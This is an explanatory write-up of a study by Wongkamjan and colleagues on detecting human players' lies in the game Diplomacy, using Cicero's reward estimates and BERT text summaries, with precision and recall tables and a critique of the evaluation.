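### Temptation and lying in Diplomacy

Wongkamjan and colleagues' Diplomacy detector uses expected rewards, so it doesn't need to estimate beliefs. Senders' own marks on their lies are a different human standard from an observer's impression. They are useful because the recipients were poor judges, who spotted about a fifth of the lies and were right in only a quarter of their suspicions.

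The software translates a message into a formal description of who will do what, and then into game orders. Cicero predicts the moves the players would otherwise make, and its value function supplies the rewards. In one example, Austria asks Italy to support an Austrian army in Serbia and promises to hold still. Italy would otherwise attack Vienna, and Austria could use the opportunity to attack Trieste.

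| Quantity | Comparison | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Bait | Italy's gain from giving support instead of attacking Vienna, if Austria holds | 0.054 |
| Switch | Italy's loss, having given support, if Austria attacks Trieste instead of holding | 0.102 |
| Edge | Austria's gain from Italy's support when Austria attacks Trieste | 0.011 |

All three values are positive, so the offer is attractive to Italy but dangerous to accept, and Austria profits from betraying Italy. The switch minus the bait is 0.048, which is how much worse off Italy is after being betrayed than if it had attacked Vienna while Austria held still. This difference is a version of the listener's loss, with that attack as the baseline.

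The full detector feeds the three values into a neural network, along with a numerical summary of the message that the language model BERT generates. Its precision looks high compared with the alternatives, but the appendix helps show where that performance comes from.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| The players' own suspicions | 0.252 | 0.203 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judging the message directly | 0.095 | 0.551 |
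| Llama 3.1 8B, with bait, switch and edge added | 0.081 | 0.575 |
| A threshold for each of the three values | 0.140 | 0.429 |
| A weighted sum of the three values | 0.250 | 0.214 |
| The three values and a BERT summary of the text | 0.950 | 0.238 |
| The three values and a RoBERTa summary of the text | 0.767 | 0.413 |

On their own, the reward differences did about as well as the players. This makes sense because they measure the incentive to betray. Betrayal is often profitable in Diplomacy, and a player who resists it produces the same three values as one who doesn't. Precision jumped when the network also received the message text, and replacing BERT with RoBERTa, a related model, changed the results considerably. Wongkamjan and colleagues report no version of the network that uses text alone, so the text might account for most of the success.

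The training and test messages also came from the same 12 games, so a network that reads text could have learned the habits of particular players. Even without this problem, 19 correct flags out of 20 give a 95% interval for precision of about 0.75 to nearly 1. The lower figure of 0.727, from a separate collection of games, is probably the better estimate.

The language-model comparison is also weak because it used Llama 3.1 8B, which was a small model even in 2024 and tended to treat any difference between a player's promise and Cicero's predicted move as a sign of deception. It flagged 45.5% of the messages. Asking it to reason step by step didn't help, but that is weak evidence of how larger or newer models would do.

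A detector that misses three in four lies may still be useful to players if it rarely raises a false alarm. Wongkamjan and colleagues want their detector to make people pause before accepting a suspicious offer. They have not yet tested it in live games, where liars could learn which offers trigger it.
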